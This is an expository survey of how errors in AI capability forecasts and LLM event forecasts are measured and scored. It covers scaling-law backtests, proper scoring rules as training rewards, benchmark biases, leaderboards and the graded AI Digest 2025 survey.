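Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results from 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 such curves. They used least squares to fit the curves but judged the predictions by percentage error, which they call absolute relative error. The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. They don't think anyone should expect much better, because training the same model again from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. Assuming that the large model would do no better than the small ones gave an average error of 18%.

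Percentage error favours low forecasts, and a lower loss means a more capable model, so scoring loss forecasts this way rewards predicting too much capability, but the bias is tiny. For a lognormal quantity with 4% uncertainty, the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is 0.2% below the median, and with 20% uncertainty it is about 3% below.

A more serious problem is that the floor makes errors look small. Suppose the floor is 1.7, the prediction is 2.06 and the actual loss is 2.0. The error is 3% of the loss, but 20% of the 0.3 that better training could still remove. Researchers can't easily correct for this because they don't know the floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that if they knew it, fitting the curve would essentially be drawing a straight line on logarithmic scales.

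### Points and percentages of accuracy

Errors in predicted accuracy are harder to compare, because "2%" can mean two percentage points or 2% of the actual score.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks from the results of eight smaller models. They report an average error of 1.55%, meaning percentage points. Models improve on some questions much earlier than on others, so a single curve fits a whole benchmark badly. Xu and colleagues therefore had each small model answer every question 100 times and grouped the questions whose success rates rose in similar ways. They fitted a curve to each group, dropped the groups without a usable trend, and converted the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score for the whole benchmark.

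The method's largest error was 2.68 points, while four existing methods had average errors of 3.1 to 5.3 points. On a model with a different architecture, the method's average error rose to 3.1 points and its largest to 8.1. The conversion step can also draw on outside models such as Qwen2-72B, so the prediction doesn't always come from small models alone.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the curve with a small neural network that takes the first 20% of a training run and predicts accuracy over the rest. They trained it on runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters and tested it on models with up to 12 billion. Its mean absolute error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped curve, even though they gave the curve the model's true future loss. Absolute error also suits their forecasts, because they trained the network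 with quantile loss and graded its median prediction. The network's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6% of outcomes, close to the intended 80%.

An error of two points can still be poor if scores hardly vary. On Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, always predicting the task's past average would give an error of only 2.4 points. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short text, the same method would give an error of 6.6 points, while the network's error was 0.5.

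Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give errors both in points and as a percentage of the actual score. They trained 16 "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute of the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. On eight multiple-choice tasks, their two-stage method was off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. The percentage errors for the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.0% to 16.9%.

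Whether errors are given in percentage points or as percentages of the actual score affects which predictions look bad. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy *Q* directly from compute *C* with the formula −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α. They tested it on twelve benchmarks with models trained on up to 6.7 times more compute than any used for fitting. The average error was 2.0 points, or 4.7% of the actual score. The prediction was off by 1.5 points on LBPP, a programming benchmark, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But LBPP's error is larger as a percentage, 13.4% against 9.7%, because the model scored about 11% on LBPP and about 58% on GSM8K. An average of percentage errors therefore depends heavily on the benchmarks where models do worst.

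*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) uses root mean squared error to compare six ways of predicting the best benchmark scores at a given date or level of compute, with data from 38 existing models. The method with the lowest error predicted a general ability score from the release date, then the benchmark score from that ability score. Its error was 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the benchmark score directly from the date.

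### Predicting 90% when the model achieves 95%

If a developer predicts a 90% success rate and the model achieves 95%, the percentage error is 5.3% when calculated from the success rate but 100% when calculated from the failure rate. On the log-odds scale, the error is the same size either way. This scale uses the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. There are 9 successes per failure at 90% and 19 at 95%, and the natural logarithms of these numbers are 2.197 and 2.944, so the error is 0.747. Using failures per success instead only reverses the sign.

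| Predicted | Achieved | Miss in points | Percentage error on successes | Percentage error on failures | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5 | 9.1% | 11% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 5.3% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 5.6% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 1.0% | 100% | 0.70 |

Counting failures instead of successes can also change the best forecast. If a forecaster thinks scores of 80%, 90% and 98% are equally likely, her best answer under percentage error on successes is 90%, her median. On failures, the outcomes become 20%, 10% and 2%, and her best answer is 2%, which means a very optimistic score of 98%. Percentage error on successes can be strongly biased too. On a hard new benchmark where scores of 5%, 15% and 45% are equally likely, the best answer is 5%.

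Absolute error doesn't have this problem, because the median minimizes expected error on both the points scale and the log-odds scale. The two scales can still rank forecasters differently. If the outcome is 95%, a forecast of 99% misses by 4 points and a forecast of 90% misses by 5, so the 99% forecast scores better. In log-odds, the misses are 1.65 and 0.75, which puts the 90% forecast ahead. The 90% forecast implied twice as many failures as occurred, while the 99% forecast implied only a fifth as many.

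Percentage points suit questions about how much work an AI system will complete, since an extra solved task is worth about the same whether the system solves 50% of tasks or 90%. For questions about reliability, it is better to measure failure rates. If a job has ten steps and any failure ruins it, a system that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes the job 35% of the time, and one that succeeds at 95% finishes it 60% of the time. A grader who uses failure rates should compare the forecast with the outcome by log-ratio error, to avoid the bias of percentage error.

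Log-odds are suited to questions about the underlying trend. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common form of scaling law in which the log-odds of a score rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. On this scale, a trend can continue at a steady rate while the score itself levels off.

But log-odds magnify noise near the ceiling. On a benchmark with 200 questions, one extra mistake lowers the log-odds by 0.41 if the score is 99%, but by only 0.02 if it is 50%. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%. Wrongly labelled questions can put the real ceiling below 100%, and Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula that allows for this.

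Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, because guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%. Krajewski and colleagues rescale these scores so that guessing counts as zero. In the example of 90% and 95%, rescaling raises the percentage error on successes from 5.3% to 7.1% and leaves the error on failures at 100%.

### Too high or too low?

Most of these studies publish errors without a sign, so readers can't tell whether the methods tend to predict too much capability or too little. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) proposed average percentage error as a standard measure and recommended keeping the sign when predicting a single model. Most later researchers didn't follow this advice. Choshen and colleagues list the missing sign among their study's limitations.

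*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It fits a formula that includes training compute and prompt length to 12 versions of Llama 2, then reports signed errors for five other models on three kinds of task.

| Study | Main error measure | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues | Percentage error on loss | Not reported |
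| Bhagia and colleagues | Percentage error and points | Described for two tasks, both too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Root mean squared error | Not reported for the backtest |
| Xu and colleagues | Points | Not in the table of errors |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Points and percentage error | Not in the tables of errors |
| Hu and colleagues | Points | Described for one task |
| Montgomery and colleagues | Signed points | Reported for all 15 predictions |

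The predictions in the Montgomery study missed by an average of 5.9 points, ignoring the sign, and were too low by an average of 2.3 points. Most of that bias came from one small model, Gemma-2-2B, which did 26 points better than predicted on common-sense reasoning. Without that result, the bias is 0.6 points. For the two models with the most training compute, five of the six predictions were too high, and the average across all six was 3 points too high. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the formula may exaggerate how much extra compute helps.

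A single average of signed errors can also mislead. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Hu and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve's prediction was too high for a model with 150 million parameters and too low for one with 1 billion. These errors would partly cancel in an average, even though the second is more worrying for anyone extrapolating to larger models. Researchers should report signed errors separately by model size.

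In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by January 2026. They warned that this forecast might be too low because their method didn't account for models that use more computation while answering.

### Leaving out the unpredictable tasks

Reported errors also depend on which tasks the researchers include. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a close linear relationship between suitably transformed loss and performance in only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

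Suppose a method misses by 2 points on the 18 smooth tasks and by 8 on the other 28. Its average error is 5.7 points, but a study that included only the smooth tasks would report 2. The 39% applies to one set of tasks and one type of curve, so the other 61% may still be predictable. For example, a sudden jump may follow an S-shaped curve, which a more flexible method might predict.

Selecting which tasks to include doesn't always make results look better. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the small models' results on them were noisy, but still published the prediction errors on both for the 7-billion-parameter model. The average percentage error is 5.9% on the eight tasks they kept and 5.8% on all ten. The ten-task average is this low partly by luck, since on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the predicted loss was off by 11.4% but the final predicted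 accuracy was off by only 1.8%.

The timing of the selection also matters. Bhagia and colleagues propose measuring noise in the largest of the small models, which a developer can do before training the large one. If the developer then makes predictions only for the tasks with little noise, the average error on those tasks is a reliable guide to the error to expect. Removing tasks after seeing the large model's results would make the average error useless as a guide. Xu and colleagues dropped unpredictable questions from their fits but tested their prediction on the whole benchmark, so their error of 1.55 points covers the dropped questions too.

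Pimpale and colleagues' backtest has a subtler selection effect, which favours high forecasts. They calculated errors only for models that set a new record, so if a method predicted rapid progress in a test period without one, that mistake would not have counted towards its error.

Even a task that scales smoothly in one study may not do so in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Scores followed a clean trend in one study and changed direction in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Zhang and colleagues found that published scores for the same model on the same task often vary, typically by up to 10 points. A forecast error of one or two points is therefore realistic only if the developer controls the whole test.

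### Would another measure change the rankings?

Two studies scored the same predictions in more than one way. Krajewski and colleagues compared their direct formula with two versions of the two-stage method.

| Two-stage version | Average error in points | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.67% |
| S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.35% |

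The straight line had a smaller error than the S-shaped curve when measured in points, but a larger one when measured in percentages. Both differences are tiny compared with the variation between benchmarks, so neither version is clearly better. The direct formula had a smaller error than both versions on either measure.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) made 72 predictions of the error rates of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Its fitted curve came within 2 percentage points of the measured error rate in 72% of cases, compared with 46% and 54% for two straight lines. When the test was changed to coming within 25% of the measured rate, the curve still succeeded in 72% of cases, but the lines fell to 18% and 43%, which widened the curve's lead.

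These are only two cases, and neither shows a biased method beating a better one. For the other studies, the theory shows which errors each measure favours, but we would need the prediction and outcome for every model and task to know whether a ranking would change. Choshen and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues have both released their underlying results, so others could refit the curves and check.

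Changing the measure probably matters less for these backtests than for forecasts further ahead, which are much more uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. If the waiting time from February 2025 is roughly lognormal, it is uncertain by about a factor of 2. The forecast that minimizes expected percentage error would then be around March 2026, nine months before their central estimate.

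## Language models as forecasters: how the score shapes the forecast

Language models also forecast events. A developer gives the model a question and some news articles, and the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. Graders rank these models by score, and developers use scores as the reward in training.

### Training on five proper rules

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five different rewards. The 7,076 training questions asked whether events in the news would happen, such as US consumer prices rising by at least 4% in a year. They kept another 965 questions for testing, 28.5% of which resolved Yes.

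All five rewards are strictly proper, so a forecaster maximizes its expected reward only by reporting its true probability. Three are the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two let the designer choose which cut-offs count most. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low cut-offs, and Beta(8,8) gives most weight to cut-offs near 50%.

For each training question, the model wrote eight answers. The training program subtracted the average reward of the eight from each answer's reward, then made the above-average answers more likely. Larger gaps between rewards therefore change the model more, and the five rules produce different gaps. If an event happens, the gap in reward between forecasts of 2% and 10% is 11 times the gap between forecasts of 50% and 58% under the log score, but only twice as large under the Brier score.

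| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 5.7 points |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 9.5 points |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 11.0 points |

Lower is better in every column. For comparison, forecasting 28.5% every time would give a Brier score of 0.204.

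The model trained on Beta(8,8) improved least and stayed poorly calibrated, probably because Beta(8,8) weights a cut-off of 50% more than 100,000 times as heavily as one of 5%. The reward therefore barely changes if the model forecasts 10% instead of 1% for an unlikely event, and most of these events were unlikely.

The log-trained model had the best log score and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, but this pattern disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained both versions three more times. The log-trained models then had the better average Brier score too (0.1651 against 0.1662), and runs with the same reward differed by up to 0.005. A gap of 0.001 is also very hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over a prediction market takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an advantage half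 that size takes four times as many. If the same scaling held here, detecting a gap of 0.001 would take well over 100,000 questions.

The Brier-trained and log-trained models still differed in the kind of error they made across the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each forecaster's performance into bias (forecasts too high or too low on average), information (how well forecasts follow what happens) and noise (random scatter). The Brier-trained models had more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less noise. Noise partly cancels when a user combines several answers. In the original runs, taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. A developer might therefore prefer the Brier reward for a system that combines many answers and the log reward for one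 that gives a single answer, although results from one base model and one set of questions are weak evidence for that choice.

The five versions also wrote answers of very different lengths, so they used different amounts of computation. The Beta(8,8) version wrote the longest answers, which averaged about seven times the length of the shortest.

The experiment is consistent with the theory of proper scoring. Propriety determines which forecast scores best on average, but a model with limited training doesn't reach that forecast, and the rule's penalties for wrong forecasts influence which forecast it gives instead.

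#### How a training step can undo propriety

GRPO, a common training method, also divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the answers to the same question. Turtel and colleagues left this step out. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that dividing by the spread can change the probability a model learns to give under a proper reward.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to 10%. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast changes the score nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. This exactly offsets the event being nine times less likely to happen than not. Dividing the rewards by their spread removes this balance, because the spread is also nine times larger when the event happens. The more frequent "no" outcomes then dominate and push the forecast down. By Ye and colleagues' formula, which assumes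 many answers per question, the target of training would be about 1.2% instead of 10%. As the forecasts fall, the target falls too, and the forecasts move towards 0%, just as they would under the improper linear score.

With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the extra step made the probability scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

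### Accuracy and the constant answer

Accuracy is not a strictly proper score, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend it only as a sanity check. The CUSP benchmark shows how misleading accuracy can be.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built CUSP from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned real findings into questions of the form "will a method achieve this by a given date?", to which the answer is Yes, then altered a detail to make questions to which the answer is No. After quality checks, 2,755 Yes questions and 3,656 No questions remained, so always answering No would be right 57.0% of the time. On events after their training data ended, the six models were right between 45.3% and 52.6%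 of the time, according to the main results table (the text gives 43.5% as the lowest figure).

The next table covers all the yes/no questions, whether or not the events came after a model's training data ended.

| Model | Right on real findings | Right on altered findings | Right overall | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 76.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 77.6% | 51.8% | 47.6% |
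| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 70.0% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 39.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93.2% | 9.2% | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| Always No | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy here mostly measures how often a model answers No. A model answering at random would be right 44% of the time if it answered No to 10% of the questions, and 54% if it answered No to 80%. If real and altered findings count equally, LLaMA 3.3 rises from last to second and GPT-OSS-20B falls from second to last. Every model then scores close to 50%, so none could reliably distinguish real findings from altered ones.

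A proper rule would remove the advantage of always saying No. Someone who always forecast 0% would have a Brier score of 0.43, while someone who always forecast 43%, the true share of Yes answers, would score 0.245. A model could beat 0.245 only by giving real findings higher probabilities than altered ones. The Brier score would also penalize overconfidence. GPT-5.4's average confidence in its yes/no answers was 70%, but it was right half the time. A forecaster who was always 70% confident and right half the time would score 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

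Some of the No answers are also doubtful. Wu and colleagues accepted an altered question if the original paper's abstract no longer directly supported it, but a claim can be true without appearing in that abstract. In one example, they took a finding about metal particles and added the condition that the particles be smaller than 2 nanometres. The abstract gives no particle sizes, so it can't show that the altered claim is false.

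CUSP also had models predict when each result would appear, and all six tended to give dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a systematic bias in the models. But every result in the benchmark had appeared by March 2026, and the models didn't have that information. An honest forecaster who thought a result might take until 2030 would also look late, because the benchmark leaves out results that haven't been achieved yet. This is an example of the forecaster's dilemma, and it makes the late dates weak evidence that models underestimate scientific progress.

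### Calibration and rare events

Paleka and colleagues also warn that calibration can penalize useful forecasts. In their example, someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others is not perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

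The Brier score gives little credit for skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues consider a test in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. Perfect foresight on the rare events improves the Brier score on those questions only from 0.0475 to zero. A modest improvement on the 50% questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, is worth about twice as much. Under the log score, the two improvements are worth about the same (0.20 for the rare events and 0.22 for the 50% questions, if the gain on the latter comes from forecasts of 18% or 82%). A benchmark that reports only average Brier scores will tend to favour models that are good at forecasting evenly balanced questions over models that are good at identifying unlikely events that will happen.

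### Wrongly recorded outcomes

Graders sometimes record the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite mistaken or disputed resolutions on Polymarket, a prediction market, and error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool determines the outcomes. They show that, with such errors, reporting the true probability no longer earns the best expected log score.

Suppose the grader records the wrong answer on a fraction *η* of questions, regardless of the outcome. If an event's true probability is *p*, the probability that the grader records a Yes is

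*p*(1 − *η*) + (1 − *p*)*η* = *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*p*

With an error rate of 2% and a true probability of 1%, the probability that the grader records Yes is 2.96%. Two-thirds of the recorded Yes answers would be mistakes. The scoring rule is still proper for what the grader will record, so the forecast with the best expected score is also 2.96%, almost three times the true risk. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, the best forecast is 2.1%, or 21 times the true risk. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the errors don't change the best forecast.

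This matters most under the log score, because its penalties are unbounded. If the true probability is 1%, reporting 1% instead of 2.96% changes the average penalty by 0.013 under the log score and 0.0004 under the Brier score.

Forecasters can protect themselves by capping extreme probabilities. Paleka and colleagues calculate the best cap for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, when these are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the error rate is *η*, she should stay at least 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*) away from both 0% and 100%. With 2% errors, her forecasts should therefore stay between 3.8% and 96.2%. The average benefit is only 0.0008 on a log score of 0.52, because few questions in this example are near the extremes. It would be larger on a set of questions about rare events. Turtel and colleagues also used a cap, limiting all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% in training.

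Capping is sensible for someone trying to win, but it makes the forecasts less useful for judging rare dangers. With a floor of 3.8%, a one-in-a-thousand risk looks the same as a one-in-thirty risk. A reader can't tell whether a bot's forecast of 4% is its actual estimate or a number raised to protect its score. Graders could reduce the problem by checking every surprising outcome a second time, or by publishing their error rate so that readers can correct for it.

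### How leaderboards adjust for difficulty

Two leaderboards rank AI systems on real questions: ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. New models keep joining, so the systems don't all answer the same questions, and a raw average would favour systems that happened to get easy questions.

ForecastBench uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which corrects for the estimated difficulty of each question. Suppose one model scores 0.10 on questions where forecasters typically score 0.12, and another scores 0.15 on questions where forecasters typically score 0.20. The first has the better raw score, but the second beats the typical forecaster by more (0.05 against 0.02).

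FutureEval uses peer scores, which compare a forecaster's log score with those of others on the same question. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so it doesn't count against those who attempted it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus fits each system's skill score to its head-to-head results using ridge regression, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. This helps stop a system from reaching the top on a few lucky questions.

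Because peer scores use logarithms, they also give bots a reason to avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose one bot gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 2%. Metaculus multiplies differences in log score by 100, so the first bot gains 1.9 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 300 if it does. If the true probability is 0.1%, the first bot gains an average of 1.6 points per question. But if the grader gets 2% of answers wrong, the first bot loses an average of 4.4 points per question, even though its probability is correct.

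Neither adjustment deals with questions that depend on the same hidden event. In Paleka and colleagues' example, a secret coin toss decides whether every question in a test has a two-in-three or a one-in-three chance of resolving Yes. The calibrated forecast is 50% on every question. If one rival always says 67% and another always says 33%, then given enough questions, one of them will almost certainly beat the calibrated forecaster. When graders test many models on one period, the top model may have come first because of a lucky guess about an election or a war. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

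### Comparing forecasts with known probabilities

Real events happen once, so graders never learn whether a forecast of 10% was right. ForecastBench-Sim avoids this problem by asking about simulated worlds. Lee and colleagues pause a simulation, describe its state to the model in a written report, and ask what will happen next. They then run the simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. If an event happens in 30 runs, its probability is about 3%, and the grader can compare the forecast with that figure. The program also records the outcomes, so there are no disputes over how a question resolved.

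Lee and colleagues tested 24 language models on a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic model. In the city game, they asked about 940 rare events with an average probability of 1.5%. Every language model overestimated the probability of these events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. More capable models overestimated it less.

Two features of the test exaggerate this result. Lee and colleagues chose the questions because their true probabilities were low, and when a probability is close to zero, most errors can only be overestimates. The models also saw only a report, while the replays started from the full state of the game, which includes information missing from the report. Still, always forecasting the rate at which similar events happened in other cities did better than 8 of the 24 models, so missing information is a poor explanation for at least those models'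 errors.

For quantities, the models made the opposite error. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. Lee and colleagues then tested 28 models on historical US measles counts, and outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. Both tests involve quantities that can grow quickly, so a language model's upper bound on such a quantity is likely to be too low.

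Models' rankings on the simulated worlds correlated strongly with their FutureEval rankings (0.90) but only weakly with their ForecastBench rankings (0.37). A model's rank evidently depends on the questions and scoring method as well as on its skill.

### Language models against professional forecasters

As of December 2026, the best AI systems are close to the level of the best human forecasters. Lee and colleagues cite a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which concluded that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. In their own summary of recent results, Lee and colleagues write more cautiously that language models are approaching the best human forecasters.

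A model that reaches parity on a leaderboard might do worse without human forecasts to draw on. Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a model with web search can find the market's probability and repeat it. They propose giving every system the market's forecast and scoring only how much the system improves on it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark similarly subtracts the system's Brier score from the market's, so a system that copies the market scores zero.

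## Graded forecasts of AI capability

Many published forecasts of AI progress have now passed their deadlines. Graders have reported the results in leaderboard points, in standard deviations, as the pace of actual progress relative to the pace in a scenario, and as the number of correct forecasts. In several cases, another method would have changed the verdict.

### The AI Digest survey

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question. The survey asked for the best scores on five benchmarks, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times twelve), and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. It also asked whether OpenAI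 would raise its ratings of four kinds of risk. For each quantity, the survey's forecast is the median of the respondents' median forecasts.

Epoch AI published the results, including how often the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; an expert solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
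| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

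Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, and it was most struck by their underestimate of revenue. Whether revenue was their worst forecast depends on the error measure.

| Median forecast | Percentage error | Forecast-relative error | Log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (too low) | 47% | 90% | 0.93 doublings |
| Public concern (too high) | 220% | 69% | 1.68 doublings |

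The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and the forecast of public concern was too high by a factor of 3.2. Log-ratio error makes the public concern miss 1.8 times as large as the revenue miss, while percentage error makes it 4.6 times as large. Under forecast-relative error, the revenue miss is larger. If people had overestimated revenue by the same factor, their percentage error would have been 90% instead of 47%.

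On these two questions, percentage error makes the survey look worse than a forecast of no change. A forecast that revenue would stay at $4.7 billion and concern at 0.45% has an average percentage error of 56%, against 134% for the survey's medians. Under log-ratio error, the medians do better, with an average error of 1.30 doublings against 1.58. The no-change forecast was wrong about revenue by a factor of more than six, but the percentage error of a low forecast cannot exceed 100%. Log-ratio error suits the survey's forecasts better because respondents gave medians. Across all seven quantities, the survey has a smaller error than the no-change forecast under both measures.

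The benchmark results depend less on the choice of error measure. For the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the misses rank in the same order in percentage points and in log-odds, and only the gaps between them change. The forecast for OSWorld missed by 13 points and the one for SWE-bench Verified by 7, but in log-odds the misses are almost equal (0.57 and 0.55) because SWE-bench Verified's score was closer to 100%. The Cybench forecast had the largest miss on both scales.

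About 77% of all the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. Coverage ranged from 57.7% for revenue to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified. This range is weak evidence that people were overconfident about revenue in particular, since all the intervals on a question share one outcome. Coverage also doesn't reward narrow intervals, whereas quantile loss on the two ends would. An interval of "0% to 100%" would always contain the outcome for a benchmark scored as a percentage.

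#### The leaderboard

The survey also ranked individual respondents. Epoch AI reports that their scores ranged from about −6 to 2 but does not give the formula. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected this later averaged +0.059, a difference that chance could easily explain. Averages so close to zero suggest that the scores measured performance relative to other respondents.

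A relative score hardly penalizes an error that everyone shares. Cotra, who came third overall, writes in a review of her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion. But the survey's median was $16 billion, so she would have lost few points to the others. A high rank on such a leaderboard is good evidence that someone forecasts better than their peers, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the whole group's forecasts were too low.

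Some respondents also had better information than others. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored about 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous best of 2%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, ranked 41st of all 413 forecasters but 8th of the 138 who answered before the announcement, according to the project. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but the median of the earlier forecasts was too low, at below 24%, and Epoch AI puts the median of the later ones about 10% too high.

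### When the outcome depends on the measurement

Several of the survey's outcomes could reasonably have been different. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast of 1.1 was too low. Epoch AI first recorded OSWorld's outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the survey's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

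The 0.625% outcome for public concern is an average over several months of polling. Cotra gives the December 2025 figure as 1%. Measured against 1%, the 2% forecast's percentage error falls from 220% to 100%, and its log-ratio error falls to one doubling, about the same as for revenue.

Starting values matter too, because many people forecast by multiplying the latest figure by a growth rate. The survey showed respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the year-end total was $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion, a percentage error of 28%. When the miss is measured in doublings, the outdated figure accounts for about half of it. The other half came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

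Benchmarks can change between the forecast and the deadline. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live web pages, so a score from December is not strictly comparable with one from January. Costa's August 2026 audit of the evidence on AI progress examines how to convert scores between old and new versions of a benchmark. For six systems tested on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, a one-point difference on MMLU corresponded to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the differences were about equal on both tests.

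Suppose someone forecast a 10-point rise on MMLU, but the grader has only MMLU-Pro results, which rose by 13 points. The forecast was too low if the grader compares the two numbers directly, but right if the grader converts between them with Costa's estimate. That estimate is rough because it is based on only six systems. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% error in such a conversion would take about 23 systems for MMLU and 31 for the two versions of METR's time horizon. He asks forecasters to name the benchmark version in advance and to commit to a backtesting procedure that accounts for changes in measurement and then applies proper scoring rules or interval coverage.

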